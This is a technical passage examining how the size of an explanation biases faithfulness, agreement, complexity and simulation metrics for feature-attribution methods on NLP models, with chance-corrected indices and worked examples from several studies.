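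Zheng and colleagues checked this on coloured images of handwritten digits, which they cropped and rescaled so that the digit filled 10, 15, 20 or 25 per cent of the image. They tried three values of α and five of β, and could identify the digit's size from the flat part of the curves. The curves bent gradually rather than sharply, probably because some pixels of a digit matter more than others.

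The proof assumes that the ranking is correct, that the important elements matter equally and that the retrained copy handles the removals well. If a method ranks background pixels among the digit's own pixels, the curve can bend in the wrong place, so a plateau alone doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. The digits were also an easy case, with a clear boundary between the object and the background.

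Zheng and colleagues also tested *F-Fidelity* on text, but only to rank explanations. Retraining mattered less for text than for images. Randomly masking 10 per cent of the input cut one image classifier's accuracy from 73 to 42 per cent, while two sentiment classifiers lost only about 3 and 8 points. But ERASER's largest bin removes half the text, so these small losses don't show that text models stay accurate at every size in the average.

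Reading a size from the curve would be harder for short texts. With β = 0.1, an SNLI pair of 21 tokens allows at most two removals, and with α = 0.5 the explanation reaches that limit at four tokens. The curve would have too few steps to show clearly whether the model relied on two, three or four tokens.

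## Agreement at equal size, between methods and with people

Agreement tests measure overlap without running the model on altered text, so they avoid unnatural inputs. Size still affects them, because two long selections from a short text overlap no matter which words the methods choose.

### Overlap between two top-k lists

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists about when they consider two explanations to disagree. Of these, 21 looked for different top features and 18 for a different order among them. Nearly all (24) thought the scores themselves weren't comparable between methods. The researchers therefore ranked features by the magnitude of their scores and defined measures of overlap, including:

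- feature agreement = the number of features that appear in both top-k lists, divided by k
- rank agreement = the number of features that hold the same position in both top-k lists, divided by k

Suppose one method ranks "men", "women", "walking" and another ranks "men", "walking", "running". With k = 3, the lists share "men" and "walking", so feature agreement is 2/3. Only "men" has the same position in both, so rank agreement is 1/3.

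Both measures have a chance level, the average score of two random rankings. With n features in total, each of the k features in one list has a probability of k/n of appearing in the other, so the chance level for feature agreement is k/n. For rank agreement, the feature in any given position of one ranking has a probability of 1/n of being in the same position in the other, so the chance level is 1/n, whatever k is.

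The study used k = 5 for COMPAS, a dataset that describes criminal defendants by seven features such as age and number of prior crimes. For AG News it used k = 11, about a quarter of the words in the average text, which implies an average of about 44 words. The table gives the chance levels for both cases, assuming for the sign measures that positive and negative scores are equally likely.

| Measure | Chance level | COMPAS (n = 7, k = 5) | News text (n = 44, k = 11) |
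|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | k/n | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Sign agreement (same feature and sign) | k/2n | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Rank agreement | 1/n | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Signed rank agreement (same feature, position and sign) | 1/2n | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Pairwise rank agreement (share of feature pairs in the same order) | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rank correlation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On COMPAS, which has seven features, two random rankings share on average 71 per cent of their top five. Any two sets of five must have at least three features in common, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6. Krishna and colleagues call a disagreement non-trivial when fewer than 75 per cent of the features agree. For a single defendant, the only possible scores are 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and random rankings score 0.8 or more 52 per cent of the time.

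This affects several of the study's comparisons. On COMPAS, the explanation methods scored somewhat higher on feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than on the other measures. Those two measures also have the highest chance levels, so random rankings would produce the same pattern. The study also found more disagreement on text than on tables, but feature agreement could drop from 0.71 to 0.25 without any change in the methods.

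The researchers compared COMPAS with German Credit, which has more features, by setting k to 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of each dataset's features. This equalises the chance level of feature agreement, but the chance level of rank agreement still falls as the number of features rises. Rank agreement was indeed lower on German Credit. The researchers suggest that more features allow more possible rankings, which is the same chance effect.

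Comparisons between pairs of methods are safe when the data and k are the same, because every pair then has the same chance level. Chance also can't explain why rank agreement on COMPAS fell as k grew, since random rankings would score 0.14 at every k. Rank agreement is the average rate of matches over the first k positions. If two methods match 50 per cent of the time in first place, 40 per cent in second and 30 per cent in third, rank agreement goes from 0.50 to 0.45 to 0.40. A fall therefore means that the methods agree more about the most important features than about the next ones.

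### Correcting for chance

Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* (2007), dealt with the same problem in feature selection, where repeated runs on different parts of a dataset pick different columns. Her index subtracts the overlap expected by chance and divides by the largest possible improvement on it. For two sets of k features out of n, with r in common:

index = (r − k²/n) / (k − k²/n)

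The chance-corrected index is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for random ones. Suppose two explanations of a COMPAS prediction share four of their top five features, a raw feature agreement of 0.8. With seven features to choose from, two random sets of five would share 25/7, or 3.57, on average, so the index is (4 − 3.57) / (5 − 3.57) = 0.3. If the five features were words from a 44-word text, random sets would share only 0.57 on average, and the same overlap of four would score 0.77.

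When k and n are fixed, the index can be calculated from a published average feature agreement as (average − k/n) / (1 − k/n). On AG News, the plain gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input had an average feature agreement of 0.61, which converts to an index of about 0.48. On COMPAS, the same average would convert to about −0.4, close to the lowest possible score there. The AG News figure is approximate because k = 11 is a larger share of shorter texts.

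When Kuncheva compared ten random orderings of ten features, her index stayed near zero at every k, while the uncorrected overlap rose as the sets grew. At k = n, the overlap is always complete and the index is undefined, because its formula divides zero by zero. *MCIR* (2026), which introduces an explanation method for data with correlated features, therefore omits the top-20 overlap for a dataset with 20 features.

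### When the selections differ in size

Kuncheva's index requires both sets to have the same size. For sets of different sizes, researchers often use intersection over union (also called the Jaccard index), which is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both sets. If one explanation has a tokens and the other has b, with a no larger than b, they can share at most a tokens and their union has at least b. The score therefore can't exceed a/b.

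In the example of the runners and walkers, the top token was "men" and the top span pair was "Two young women" / "Two men". The span pair contains the token, but their intersection over union is 1/5, or 0.2. Two five-token explanations with just two tokens in common would score 2/8, or 0.25. When explanations differ in size, a low score can therefore suggest strong disagreement even though the shorter explanation fits entirely inside the longer one.

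Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, looked for a measure that works for sets of varying size. They listed five properties it should have:

- It has a value for any collection of sets.
- It rises as the selections become more consistent.
- Its upper and lower limits don't depend on the number of features.
- It reaches its maximum only when all the sets are identical.
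- Its average for random sets is constant.

None of the 15 existing measures they examined had all five, so they proposed a new one. For M sets with an average size of k̄:

stability = 1 − (average of s² over the n features) / ((k̄/n) × (1 − k̄/n))

For each feature, s² = M/(M − 1) × p(1 − p), where p is the share of the sets that contain it. This variance is zero if every set contains the feature or none does, and largest if half do. The denominator is the variance expected under random selection. When all the sets have the same size, the result equals Kuncheva's index averaged over all pairs. It also equals Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of agreement between people who sort things into categories. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) uses the measure partly because it works for selections of varying size.

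The measure by Nogueira and colleagues still has a ceiling below 1 when two sets differ in size. For two sets, its formula reduces to Kuncheva's, with the average set size in place of the shared size k. Suppose a text has 21 tokens, and a seven-token explanation contains all the tokens of a four-token one. The intersection over union is 0.57, and the new measure gives 0.63. Nogueira and colleagues intend this, because the sets are not identical. They criticise an earlier measure by Wald and colleagues for giving a perfect score when half the sets lack a feature that the others include. Someone who only wants to know whether a short explanation contradicts a long one might prefer the way Wald's measure scores such sets.

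The correction for chance is also slightly off when there are only two sets and their sizes differ. It subtracts k̄²/n, but random sets of sizes a and b share fewer features on average, ab/n. With four and seven tokens out of 21, random sets average −0.03 instead of 0. With one and five tokens out of nine, they average −0.22, and "men" scores exactly 0 against the span pair that contains it. The error shrinks as the number of sets grows, so it matters less for the repeated runs that the measure was built for. For two explanations, replacing k̄²/n with ab/n in both places removes the error and gives Cohen's kappa, an older measure of agreement between two raters. "Men" and the span pair then score 0.18.

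The formula also comes with confidence intervals, but these treat the sets as independent samples from one procedure. Sets produced by six explanation methods for the same prediction are not such samples, so the intervals wouldn't have their usual meaning.

### Letting each method choose its own size

In their 2023 study of dynamic k, Kamp and colleagues measured agreement on e-SNLI between six methods: LIME, Partition SHAP (a version of SHAP that scores groups of neighbouring tokens), the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, and versions of the last two multiplied by the input. Their measure, agreement@k, has three steps:

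1. For each token, find the share of the methods that include it in their top k. This is its relevance.
2. Drop the tokens that no method selected.
3. Average the relevance of the rest.

Dropping the tokens that no method selected, which make up most of the text, keeps them from inflating the agreement score. For two methods, a token that both selected has a relevance of 1 and a token that only one selected has a relevance of 0.5. The score therefore can't fall below 0.5, even with no overlap. It equals (1 + J)/2, where J is the intersection over union, so an agreement of 0.61 means an intersection over union of only 0.22.

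With a fixed k, LIME and Partition SHAP agreed most, especially when k was small. Pairs that included Integrated Gradients or gradient × input agreed least, and their scores rose with k. Agreement with human highlights generally rose with k too. Kamp and colleagues suspected that a fixed k was unfair to some methods, so they let each method set its own number of tokens on each input. Their rule selects a token if its score is a peak, meaning that it is:

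- higher than the scores of both neighbouring tokens
- higher than the average score in the text

Suppose a method gives the tokens in "A lady in a red coat argues" the scores 0.02, 0.30, 0.05, 0.03, 0.32, 0.35 and 0.20. The average is 0.18, and the peaks are "lady" and "coat", so k = 2. A fixed k of 2 would instead select the two highest-scoring tokens, "coat" and "red". The rule therefore changes which tokens enter the explanation as well as how many, and it never selects two adjacent tokens.

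On average it gave Partition SHAP 4.5 tokens and Integrated Gradients 7.3, close to the four that people typically highlighted. Agreement improved most for Integrated Gradients and gradient × input. Gradient × input gained 0.10 over a fixed k of 1 and 0.02 over a fixed k of 4. Integrated Gradients gained 0.01 over a fixed k of 4. Neither gained anything over a fixed k above 5.

Those two methods also selected the most tokens. Two random selections of four tokens from a text of 24 have an expected agreement@k of 0.55, and two random selections of seven have 0.59. The gains of 0.01 and 0.02 over k = 4 are smaller than that difference, so the larger selections could account for them entirely. This would also explain why the gain vanished once the fixed k was about as large as the sizes the rule chose.

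Dynamic k lets the number of selected tokens differ between methods, which is the opposite of what Sun and colleagues' dynamic threshold does. This can be reasonable. If one method's scores have four clear peaks and another's have seven, any common k either cuts off some of the second method's peaks or adds minor words to the first method's list. But different sizes limit how much the methods can agree. Even if a set of 4.5 tokens were entirely inside a set of 7.3, the intersection over union would be 0.62 and the agreement@k would be 0.81.

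An equal count tests whether methods agree on the few most important tokens, while dynamic k tests whether they agree on all the tokens that stand out. To find out whether the peaks themselves improve agreement, researchers could keep the same number of highest peaks from each method, set by the method with fewer peaks. They could then compare the level of agreement with that for the same number of top-scoring tokens.

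### Shuffled scores and phrases

In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) tested dynamic k against chance. They shuffled each method's scores among the tokens of the same text, applied the peak rule to the shuffled scores, and measured agreement with the original explanation. Shuffling keeps the distribution of the scores, so a method that tends to select many tokens gets a baseline that also tends to select many. The table shows the results, along with the sizes under a corrected rule.

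| Method | Tokens selected | Agreement with its own shuffled scores | Agreement with the other methods | Tokens selected under the corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.56 to 0.78 | 3.3 |
| LIME | 5.3 | 0.57 | 0.57 to 0.78 | 3.6 |
| Gradient | 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.58 to 0.68 | 4.6 |
| Integrated Gradients × input | 5.7 | 0.58 | 0.58 to 0.64 | 3.8 |
| Gradient × input | 6.8 | 0.59 | 0.56 to 0.60 | 3.5 |
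| Integrated Gradients | 7.3 | 0.60 | 0.58 to 0.59 | 3.5 |

Integrated Gradients agreed less with every other method than with its own shuffled scores. Gradient × input exceeded its shuffled baseline with some methods but not others. These two methods had gained the most from dynamic k.

The corrected rule for dynamic k compares each peak with the average of the positive scores only, which raises the threshold for methods with many negative scores. With this rule, Integrated Gradients selected 3.5 tokens on average instead of 7.3, and every method beat its shuffled baseline. The methods' average sizes also became much more similar, ranging from 3.3 to 4.6 tokens instead of 4.5 to 7.3.

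The follow-up also examined why methods disagree about individual tokens. The gradient selected the noun in 1,951 two-word noun phrases such as "the ships", but gradient × input selected the determiner ("the") in 899 of them. Comparing tokens counts these 899 cases as disagreements, although both methods point to the same phrase. Kamp and colleagues therefore divided the texts into short grammatical phrases and counted a phrase as selected if it contained at least one selected token. With the original dynamic k, the average agreement between two methods rose from 0.61 for tokens to 0.69 for phrases.

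Larger units make agreement easier to reach by chance, because there are fewer of them. A text had 24.4 tokens on average but only 15.3 phrases. Most of the apparent benefit of phrases disappears when the scores are compared with shuffled baselines, which average about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases. The margin over these baselines is about 0.03 in both cases. The researchers calculated lower chance levels, 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for phrases, which gave phrases a margin of 0.12 against 0.07 for tokens. But those levels assume a fixed k of 4, while the scores come from dynamic k, which usually selects more units. The shuffled baselines reflect these larger selections.

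Methods can agree more than chance would predict because they share biases. In the same study, the methods that agreed most also selected similar kinds of words, while about a tenth of the top four tokens for Integrated Gradients and gradient × input were punctuation marks. Kamp and colleagues cautiously argue that agreement between independent methods is a sign of faithfulness, as when different experiments confirm a finding. The argument is weaker for methods with similar designs. LIME and Partition SHAP both hide parts of the input and measure how the output changes, so the altered text could cause the same error in both.

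### Grouping features that act together

Grammatical phrases are one way to group tokens, but the model may combine words from different phrases. Laberge and Ahmad (2026), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, choose groups based on how the features interact. They prove that interactions between groups cause the disagreements among explanation methods and among faithfulness measures. Without such interactions, a single explanation would be best on every faithfulness measure.

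The earlier review "not good", where the two words together raised the probability of "negative" from 0.50 to 0.90, shows how this works.

| Method | "not" | "good" | "not good" as one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the item to an empty text | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.40 |
| Remove the item from the full text | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Shapley value | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.40 |

All three methods give 0.40 for the group, but they give different effect sizes for the separate words. They differ even on which word has the larger effect and whether "good" counts for or against the label.

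The example also shows a drawback of grouping, because the group covers the whole text and the methods agree perfectly on an explanation that doesn't show which words mattered. Less extreme grouping causes a milder form of this problem. Merging 44 words into 22 groups while keeping k at 11 would raise the chance level of feature agreement from 0.25 to 0.50. Anyone who reports that grouping improved the overlap of top-k lists therefore has to recalculate the chance level with the number of groups as n.

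*MCIR* groups correlated features and reports the overlap between explanations for both exact features and groups. Across different samples of the data, its explanations sometimes overlapped less than those of other methods on exact features but more on groups, because they included different features from the same group. The paper warns that features in the same group aren't necessarily interchangeable in the model. If a model uses only one of two correlated features, an explanation that names the other is wrong, but the group measure counts it as a match.

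Removing interactions may not be enough to make all methods agree. *GRANITE* (2026), a method for finding regions of the data where explanations agree, gives an example where methods disagree about a feature with a simple linear effect. They disagree because the features are correlated and the methods fill in hidden values differently. *GRANITE* also uses "disagreement" only for explanations of the same kind. Under that definition, a single token and a pair of tokens can't disagree, because one describes an individual effect and the other a joint effect.

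### Agreement with human annotations

Sun and colleagues compared single tokens, token pairs and span pairs with the words that people marked. They measured agreement by average precision, which is higher when a ranking puts the marked words near the top. Precision is the share of selected tokens that people marked, and recall is the share of marked tokens that were selected. As the selection grows step by step, average precision is the sum of the precision at each step multiplied by the increase in recall at that step.

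Suppose people marked "women" and "men", and a method ranks "men" first, "walking" second and "women" third. Taking the first word gives a precision of 1 and raises recall from 0 to 0.5. Adding the second leaves recall unchanged, so it contributes nothing to average precision. Adding the third gives a precision of 2/3 and raises recall to 1. Average precision is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.83.

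To equalise the sizes, the researchers place the steps at the same token counts for all three types, following the dynamic threshold. This can remove the advantage of a precise ranking. In the guitar and banjo example, the top span pairs covered four, five and eight tokens. If people marked only "guitar" and "banjo" and a token method ranks those two words first, its ordinary average precision is 1. With the first step at four tokens, its precision at that step is 2/4, and its score falls to 0.5. The span pair "playing guitar" / "playing banjo" also scores 0.5, so the two tie even though the token method ranked the marked words ahead of all others.

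The table gives results in per cent. Each range covers the three techniques (Shapley, attention and Integrated Gradients), and the random selections are of the same type as the explanations beside them. The "words" test compares separate tokens with the tokens people marked, and the "links" test compares pairs with the pairs people linked.

| Dataset and model | Single tokens, words | Random tokens | Span pairs, words | Random span pairs | Span pairs, links | Random span pairs |
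|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, BERT | 70.7 to 77.6 | 76.3 | 75.6 to 78.3 | 77.0 | 30.2 to 57.4 | 33.8 |
| SNLI, BART | 65.7 to 73.7 | 73.3 | 76.3 to 82.8 | 70.0 | 34.2 to 47.3 | 28.3 |
| FEVER, BERT | 56.9 to 61.1 | 63.1 | 67.0 to 72.2 | 67.5 | 19.9 to 28.1 | 19.3 |
| FEVER, BART | 52.2 to 59.4 | 60.9 | 65.3 to 70.2 | 69.5 | 18.7 to 22.9 | 16.8 |

A score of 77.6 is only 1.3 points higher than the 76.3 that random tokens score. Single tokens beat random tokens in only two of the 12 combinations of dataset, model and technique, both times with attention and by at most 1.3 points.

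The high random scores suggest that the human reference covers most of the text. A random selection's precision is, on average, the share of tokens that people marked. If people had marked four tokens out of 21, as is typical of e-SNLI highlights, a random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.30. A score of 0.76 implies that they marked roughly three quarters of the tokens. This would make sense if the reference combines all the words from the phrases that annotators linked in SpanEx, as the description of the measure indicates. Almost any selection then consists mostly of marked words, so the test can hardly distinguish a good explanation from a bad one.

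The random scores also vary for reasons unrelated to explanation quality. On SNLI, random span pairs score 77.0 with BERT and 70.0 with BART, although the human annotations are the same. The baseline takes its size from each model's own span pairs, and the two models split words differently. Like the random baseline in the faithfulness tests, it also matches only the average size. Differences of two or three points between techniques therefore mean little.

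Sun and colleagues conclude that span pairs and token pairs align better with human annotations than single tokens do. On FEVER, much of this advantage comes from the form of the explanation. With BART and Shapley values, span pairs scored 68.8 on words and single tokens scored 59.4, a gap of 9.3 points. But random span pairs scored 69.5 and random tokens 60.9, so both explanations did slightly worse than chance, and relative to these baselines span pairs lead by less than one point. Random pairs probably score higher than random tokens because every pair takes words from both the claim and the evidence. FEVER claims are much shorter than the evidence, so pairs select a larger share of the claim, where annotators probably marked most of the words. Random tokens come mostly from the evidence.

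The advantage of pairs is more convincing on SNLI with BART, where all three techniques beat random selection on words for both span pairs and token pairs. Token pairs from Integrated Gradients reached 86.1 against 75.3.

The test on links distinguishes explanations better, because a random pair seldom matches one that people linked. Span pairs beat random span pairs in 11 of 12 cases, and token pairs beat random token pairs in nine. The largest margin was for attention on SNLI with BERT, where span pairs scored 57.4 against 33.8 for random span pairs. That margin is 36 per cent of the distance from chance to a perfect score. In the test on words, attention's single tokens covered 5 per cent of the equivalent distance.

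Sun and colleagues infer that pairing the right words is harder than finding them, because the best span score is 57.4 for links and 78.3 for words. The raw scores can't support this, since random span pairs drop even further, from 77.0 for words to 33.8 for links. After correction for chance, attention's span pairs did better on links than on words for both datasets and both models. On SNLI with BART, the other two techniques did better on words, so which task is harder seems to depend on the technique.

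Different techniques also did best on human agreement and on faithfulness. Shapley values were among the most comprehensive in the faithfulness tests, but on SNLI with BERT their span pairs scored 30.2 on links, below random span pairs. The model may have relied on combinations of words that people wouldn't link, in which case a faithful explanation should score badly here. The grouping algorithm could also have joined the wrong words, and agreement scores can't distinguish between these two causes.

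## Complexity and usefulness to a reader at equal length

Two explanations with the same number of words can differ in how easy they are to follow. One may put nearly all the importance on a single word, while the other divides it among ten. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, proposed using entropy to measure how widely the importance is spread.

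### Entropy and the length of the list

The calculation has two steps:

1. Divide the absolute value of each score by the sum of all the absolute values. This gives item i a share, p_i.
2. Calculate complexity = −(the sum of p_i × ln p_i over all items).

An explanation with all its importance on one item has a complexity of 0. If n items are equally important, each share is 1/n and the complexity is ln n, the highest value a list of n items can have. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) gives the range as 0 to the natural logarithm of the number of features. Raising e to the power of the complexity converts it into an equivalent number of equally important items, so a complexity of 0.69 corresponds to about two items.

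Bhatt and colleagues point out that averaging two simple explanations can produce a complex one. If one method puts all the importance on the first of two features and another puts it all on the second, both explanations have a complexity of 0. Their average gives each feature half the importance and has a complexity of 0.69, the maximum for two features.

The maximum complexity depends on the number of scores in an explanation, so it differs between types of explanation. For two ten-token texts, an explanation that scores each token has 20 scores and a maximum of 3.00, while one that scores each pair of tokens across the texts has 100 scores and a maximum of 4.61. If every token mattered equally, the pair explanation would score 1.61 higher even though both describe the same behaviour.

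Pair explanations don't always look more complex than token explanations. Suppose the importance in each text is split equally among m tokens, and a pair's score is the product of its two tokens' scores. The token explanation then has 2m equally important items, and the pair explanation has m². The pair explanation looks simpler when each text has one important token (0 against 0.69), equally complex when each has two, and more complex when each has more than two.

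Explanations that score larger units usually have lower complexity. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on models that read documents as text, layout and images. Methods that hide whole regions give one score per region, while gradient methods score every input number, so the region methods have lower complexity from the start. The researchers therefore combined every method's scores over the same words and image patches before comparing them. They also scaled each total down by the size of the group, so that a word made of three tokens wouldn't look three times as important as a word made of one.

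### Cutting every list to the same number of items

For each input, Sun and colleagues cut every list to the number of span pairs that the grouping algorithm found, keeping the highest-scored items, and rescale the remaining shares to sum to 1. This matches the number of items, whereas the dynamic threshold in their faithfulness tests matches the number of tokens. On SNLI with BERT, the lists have about 14 items. A list of 14 span pairs may cover most of the input, while a list of 14 single tokens covers only those tokens, so two explanations with the same complexity can still take different amounts of reading.

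The cut also removes a much larger share of one list than of the other. In this invented example, a span method found five pairs, while the token-pair method scored 100 pairs. The cut keeps all five span pairs but discards most of the token pairs, including any long tail of small scores.

| Method | Share of top item | Share of each of the next four | Total share of the other 95 | Complexity of full list | Complexity after cutting to five |
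|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token pairs | 0.40 | 0.025 | 0.50 | 3.36 | 0.78 |
| Span pairs | 0.60 | 0.10 | No other items | 1.23 | 1.23 |

The full token-pair list is as complex as a list of 29 equally important items. The cut removes pairs that hold half of the total importance, so rescaling raises the top pair's share from 0.40 to 0.80 and makes the list look simpler than the span list.

Reporting the share of the total score that remains after the cut would reveal this problem. In the example, that share would be 50 per cent for token pairs and 100 per cent for span pairs. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), which scores the words in a language model's vocabulary by their link to a feature inside the model, reports this share alongside the entropy of the top 10, 25, 50 and 100 words and of the whole vocabulary. However, it converts scores to shares with an exponential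 formula, so multiplying every score by ten changes the entropy, whereas it wouldn't change the measure by Bhatt and colleagues.

### Dividing by the maximum and the Gini index

Another approach keeps the full lists and divides each complexity by ln n. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanation methods for models that combine text and images, describes this as a way to make different configurations comparable. The result lies between 0 and 1, but it still changes when the list gets longer.

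The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth, takes a different approach. It sorts the n shares from smallest to largest, writes p(k) for the share in position k, and calculates:

Gini = 1 − 2 × the sum of p(k) × (n − k + ½) / n

The index is 0 when all the shares are equal and approaches 1 when one item has everything, so a higher value means a simpler explanation. *H-Sets* (2026), a method that finds groups of image features that act together, uses the index to score explanations. The index's maximum is 1 − 1/n, or 0.95 for 20 items and 0.99 for 100, so it depends on length much less than maximum entropy does.

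Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested 15 measures against six criteria, and only the Gini index met them all. Two of the criteria concern the length of the list. Under "cloning", duplicating every entry should leave the sparsity unchanged. Under "babies", adding zeros should increase it, as newborns with no money make wealth less equal. Hurley and Rickard's entropy measures use squared scores, so their results don't apply directly to the measure by Bhatt and colleagues.

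| List of scores | Complexity | Complexity divided by its maximum | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1, 1 | 1.21 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| The same list with every score duplicated | 1.91 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| The same list with four zeros added | 1.21 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Plain entropy arguably best reflects how complex an explanation is for a reader. It is higher for eight equally important reasons than for four, and eight are harder to take in. It doesn't change when four items with a score of zero are added, and these make no difference to the reader because nobody would display them. The Gini index is 0 for two equally important words and also for twenty, although Bhatt and colleagues wanted to capture the number of reasons. Adding zeros makes an explanation look simpler on both the Gini index and normalised entropy, so both measures favour token-pair methods that give most pairs a score near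 zero.

A better formula can't entirely solve this. Hurley and Rickard proved that adding zeros always increases a measure that meets the cloning criterion and two basic ones: moving importance from a large item to a small one lowers sparsity, and multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change it. They accept that cloning is debatable for some applications. When the number of entries is fixed, they recommend either the Gini index or the Hoyer measure, which fails only the cloning criterion.

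Even on lists of equal length, the measures can favour different methods. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), the Gini index favours IDGI, whose image explanations have a few extremely high values surrounded by fine-grained noise. Entropy favours the paper's own method, which produces less background noise. The paper calculates the two measures from different versions of each image, which may explain some of the disagreement. It also warns that an explanation concentrated on a few noisy pixels can score as well as one concentrated on the object.

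An explanation with low complexity can also be wrong for the input. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the example of an aerial image labelled "forest" in which trees fill nearly the whole picture. An accurate explanation would spread importance over all the trees, so it would score poorly on both entropy and the Gini index.

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of the properties that explanations should have, notes that entropy is easy to calculate but may not match how people think of complexity. It describes an alternative by Nguyen and Martínez, effective complexity, which is the smallest number of important features that must be kept for the model's expected loss to stay within a chosen tolerance. A long tail of small scores doesn't affect this count unless those features are needed to keep the loss within the tolerance. The count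 depends on the tolerance, as in other tests that fix the effect and measure the size.

### Complexity scores for tokens, pairs and spans

The table gives Sun and colleagues' results after cutting the lists. The random scores come from lists of random numbers between 0 and 1, and the maximum comes from lists of equal scores.

| Dataset and model | Type | Shapley | Attention | Integrated Gradients | Random | Maximum |
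|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, BERT | Span pairs | 2.05 | 1.11 | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.62 |
| | Token pairs | 1.72 | 1.43 | 2.30 | | |
| | Single tokens | 2.08 | 1.64 | 1.91 | | |
| FEVER, BERT | Span pairs | 2.78 | 2.22 | 2.90 | 2.98 | 3.18 |
| | Token pairs | 3.12 | 3.07 | 3.15 | | |
| | Single tokens | 2.76 | 2.22 | 2.57 | | |
| SNLI, BART | Span pairs | 1.90 | 1.93 | 1.63 | 2.36 | 2.76 |
| | Token pairs | 2.50 | 2.53 | 2.13 | | |
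| | Single tokens | 1.86 | 1.95 | 1.94 | | |
| FEVER, BART | Span pairs | 2.73 | 3.03 | 2.38 | 3.13 | 3.38 |
| | Token pairs | 3.30 | 3.36 | 2.93 | | |
| | Single tokens | 2.82 | 3.07 | 3.19 | | |

Token pairs are the most complex type in only nine of the 12 cases, although Sun and colleagues write that they are consistently more complex than single tokens and span pairs. For BERT on SNLI, token pairs are the least complex with Shapley values, at 1.72, and single tokens are the most complex with attention. Single tokens are also the most complex with Integrated Gradients for BART on FEVER. Span pairs are less complex than single tokens in seven cases, more complex in four and equally complex in one, and the differences are often small.

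The lowest score, 1.11 for attention's span pairs, is equivalent to three equally important pairs in a list of about 14. Sun and colleagues give one maximum for all three techniques, although the number of span pairs can depend on the technique. If attention produces fewer span pairs than the others, some of its advantage comes from shorter lists.

Expressing the scores as a share of the maximum also makes datasets easier to compare. For attention's single tokens with BERT, complexity rises from 1.64 on SNLI to 2.22 on FEVER, but the maximum rises almost as much, from 2.62 to 3.18, so the share rises only from 63 to 70 per cent.

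The random scores for SNLI look too low. Random numbers between 0 and 1 should give a complexity about 0.19 below the maximum (ln 2 − ½ for a long list, slightly less for a short one). The gap is 0.20 on FEVER with BERT, but 0.43 and 0.40 on SNLI. The random lists for SNLI may have been shorter than the lists used for the maximum. This affects the finding that token pairs often do worse than random, which happens in eight of the 12 cases with the printed random scores but in only five if the random scores are 0.19 below the maximum.

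Those five cases are all on FEVER, and cutting the lists may have caused them. A maximum of 3.18 implies the procedure keeps about 24 token pairs, probably out of several hundred. The highest scores in such a long list may be close together. Any cut list would then be near the maximum, even if the full list had a clear peak and a long tail. Reporting the share of the total score in the top 24 pairs would help test this.

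### Predicting a model from its explanations

A simple explanation isn't necessarily useful. One test of usefulness is simulation, which checks whether an explanation helps somebody predict what the model will do. Sun and colleagues use a second model in place of a person, citing earlier work in which such automated tests correlated with human judgements. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record the original model's predictions.
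2. Train a second model with the same architecture to reproduce them from the input text alone.
3. Train another copy on the text together with an explanation. Both copies predict from the whole text, so the explanation only adds emphasis.
4. On new inputs, compare how well the two copies predict the original model, giving explanations only to the copy that trained with them.

The explanation contains the tokens of the top span pair, or the same number of tokens from the other two types. Sun and colleagues tried adding it either by putting angle brackets around the selected words in the text and adding their rank, or by appending the selected words to the end. Gains in the table are in F1 points over the copy without explanations, which scored between 73.4 and 84.7.

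| Model and format | Span pairs best | Gain with span pairs | Gain with token pairs | Gain with single tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, brackets | 5 of 6 | 2.0 to 5.2 | 0.6 to 4.3 | 1.0 to 3.9 |
| BERT, words appended | 2 of 6 | 2.4 to 5.9 | 1.7 to 5.5 | 1.6 to 5.7 |
| BART, brackets | 5 of 6 | 1.8 to 7.9 | 1.3 to 5.5 | 0.7 to 8.3 |
| BART, words appended | 6 of 6 | 1.2 to 6.9 | 0.5 to 2.7 | 0.3 to 4.2 |

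For the main results, which use brackets, Sun and colleagues report that span pairs were best in nine of 12 cases, but their detailed results show ten. On FEVER with BART and Shapley values, they mark single tokens as having the largest gain (6.7 points), but span pairs gained 7.2. They also highlight the gain of up to 7.9 points from span pairs on SNLI with Shapley values, although single tokens gained 8.3 in the same setting.

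Changing the format can matter more than changing the type of explanation. Those single tokens added 8.3 points with brackets but only 3.4 when appended to the text. With BERT, span pairs won in five cases with brackets but only two when the words were appended. Appending worked better for BERT in 11 of 18 comparisons, although Sun and colleagues write that it consistently does. For BART, brackets worked better in 17 of 18.

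Explanations with the same number of tokens can also add different numbers of symbols to the text. In the earlier example, the top span pair is "playing guitar" / "playing banjo". Marking these as spans takes two sets of brackets and two rank marks, while marking the same four words as single tokens takes four of each. The extra symbols could make the text harder for the second model to read, which might account for some of the advantage of span pairs.

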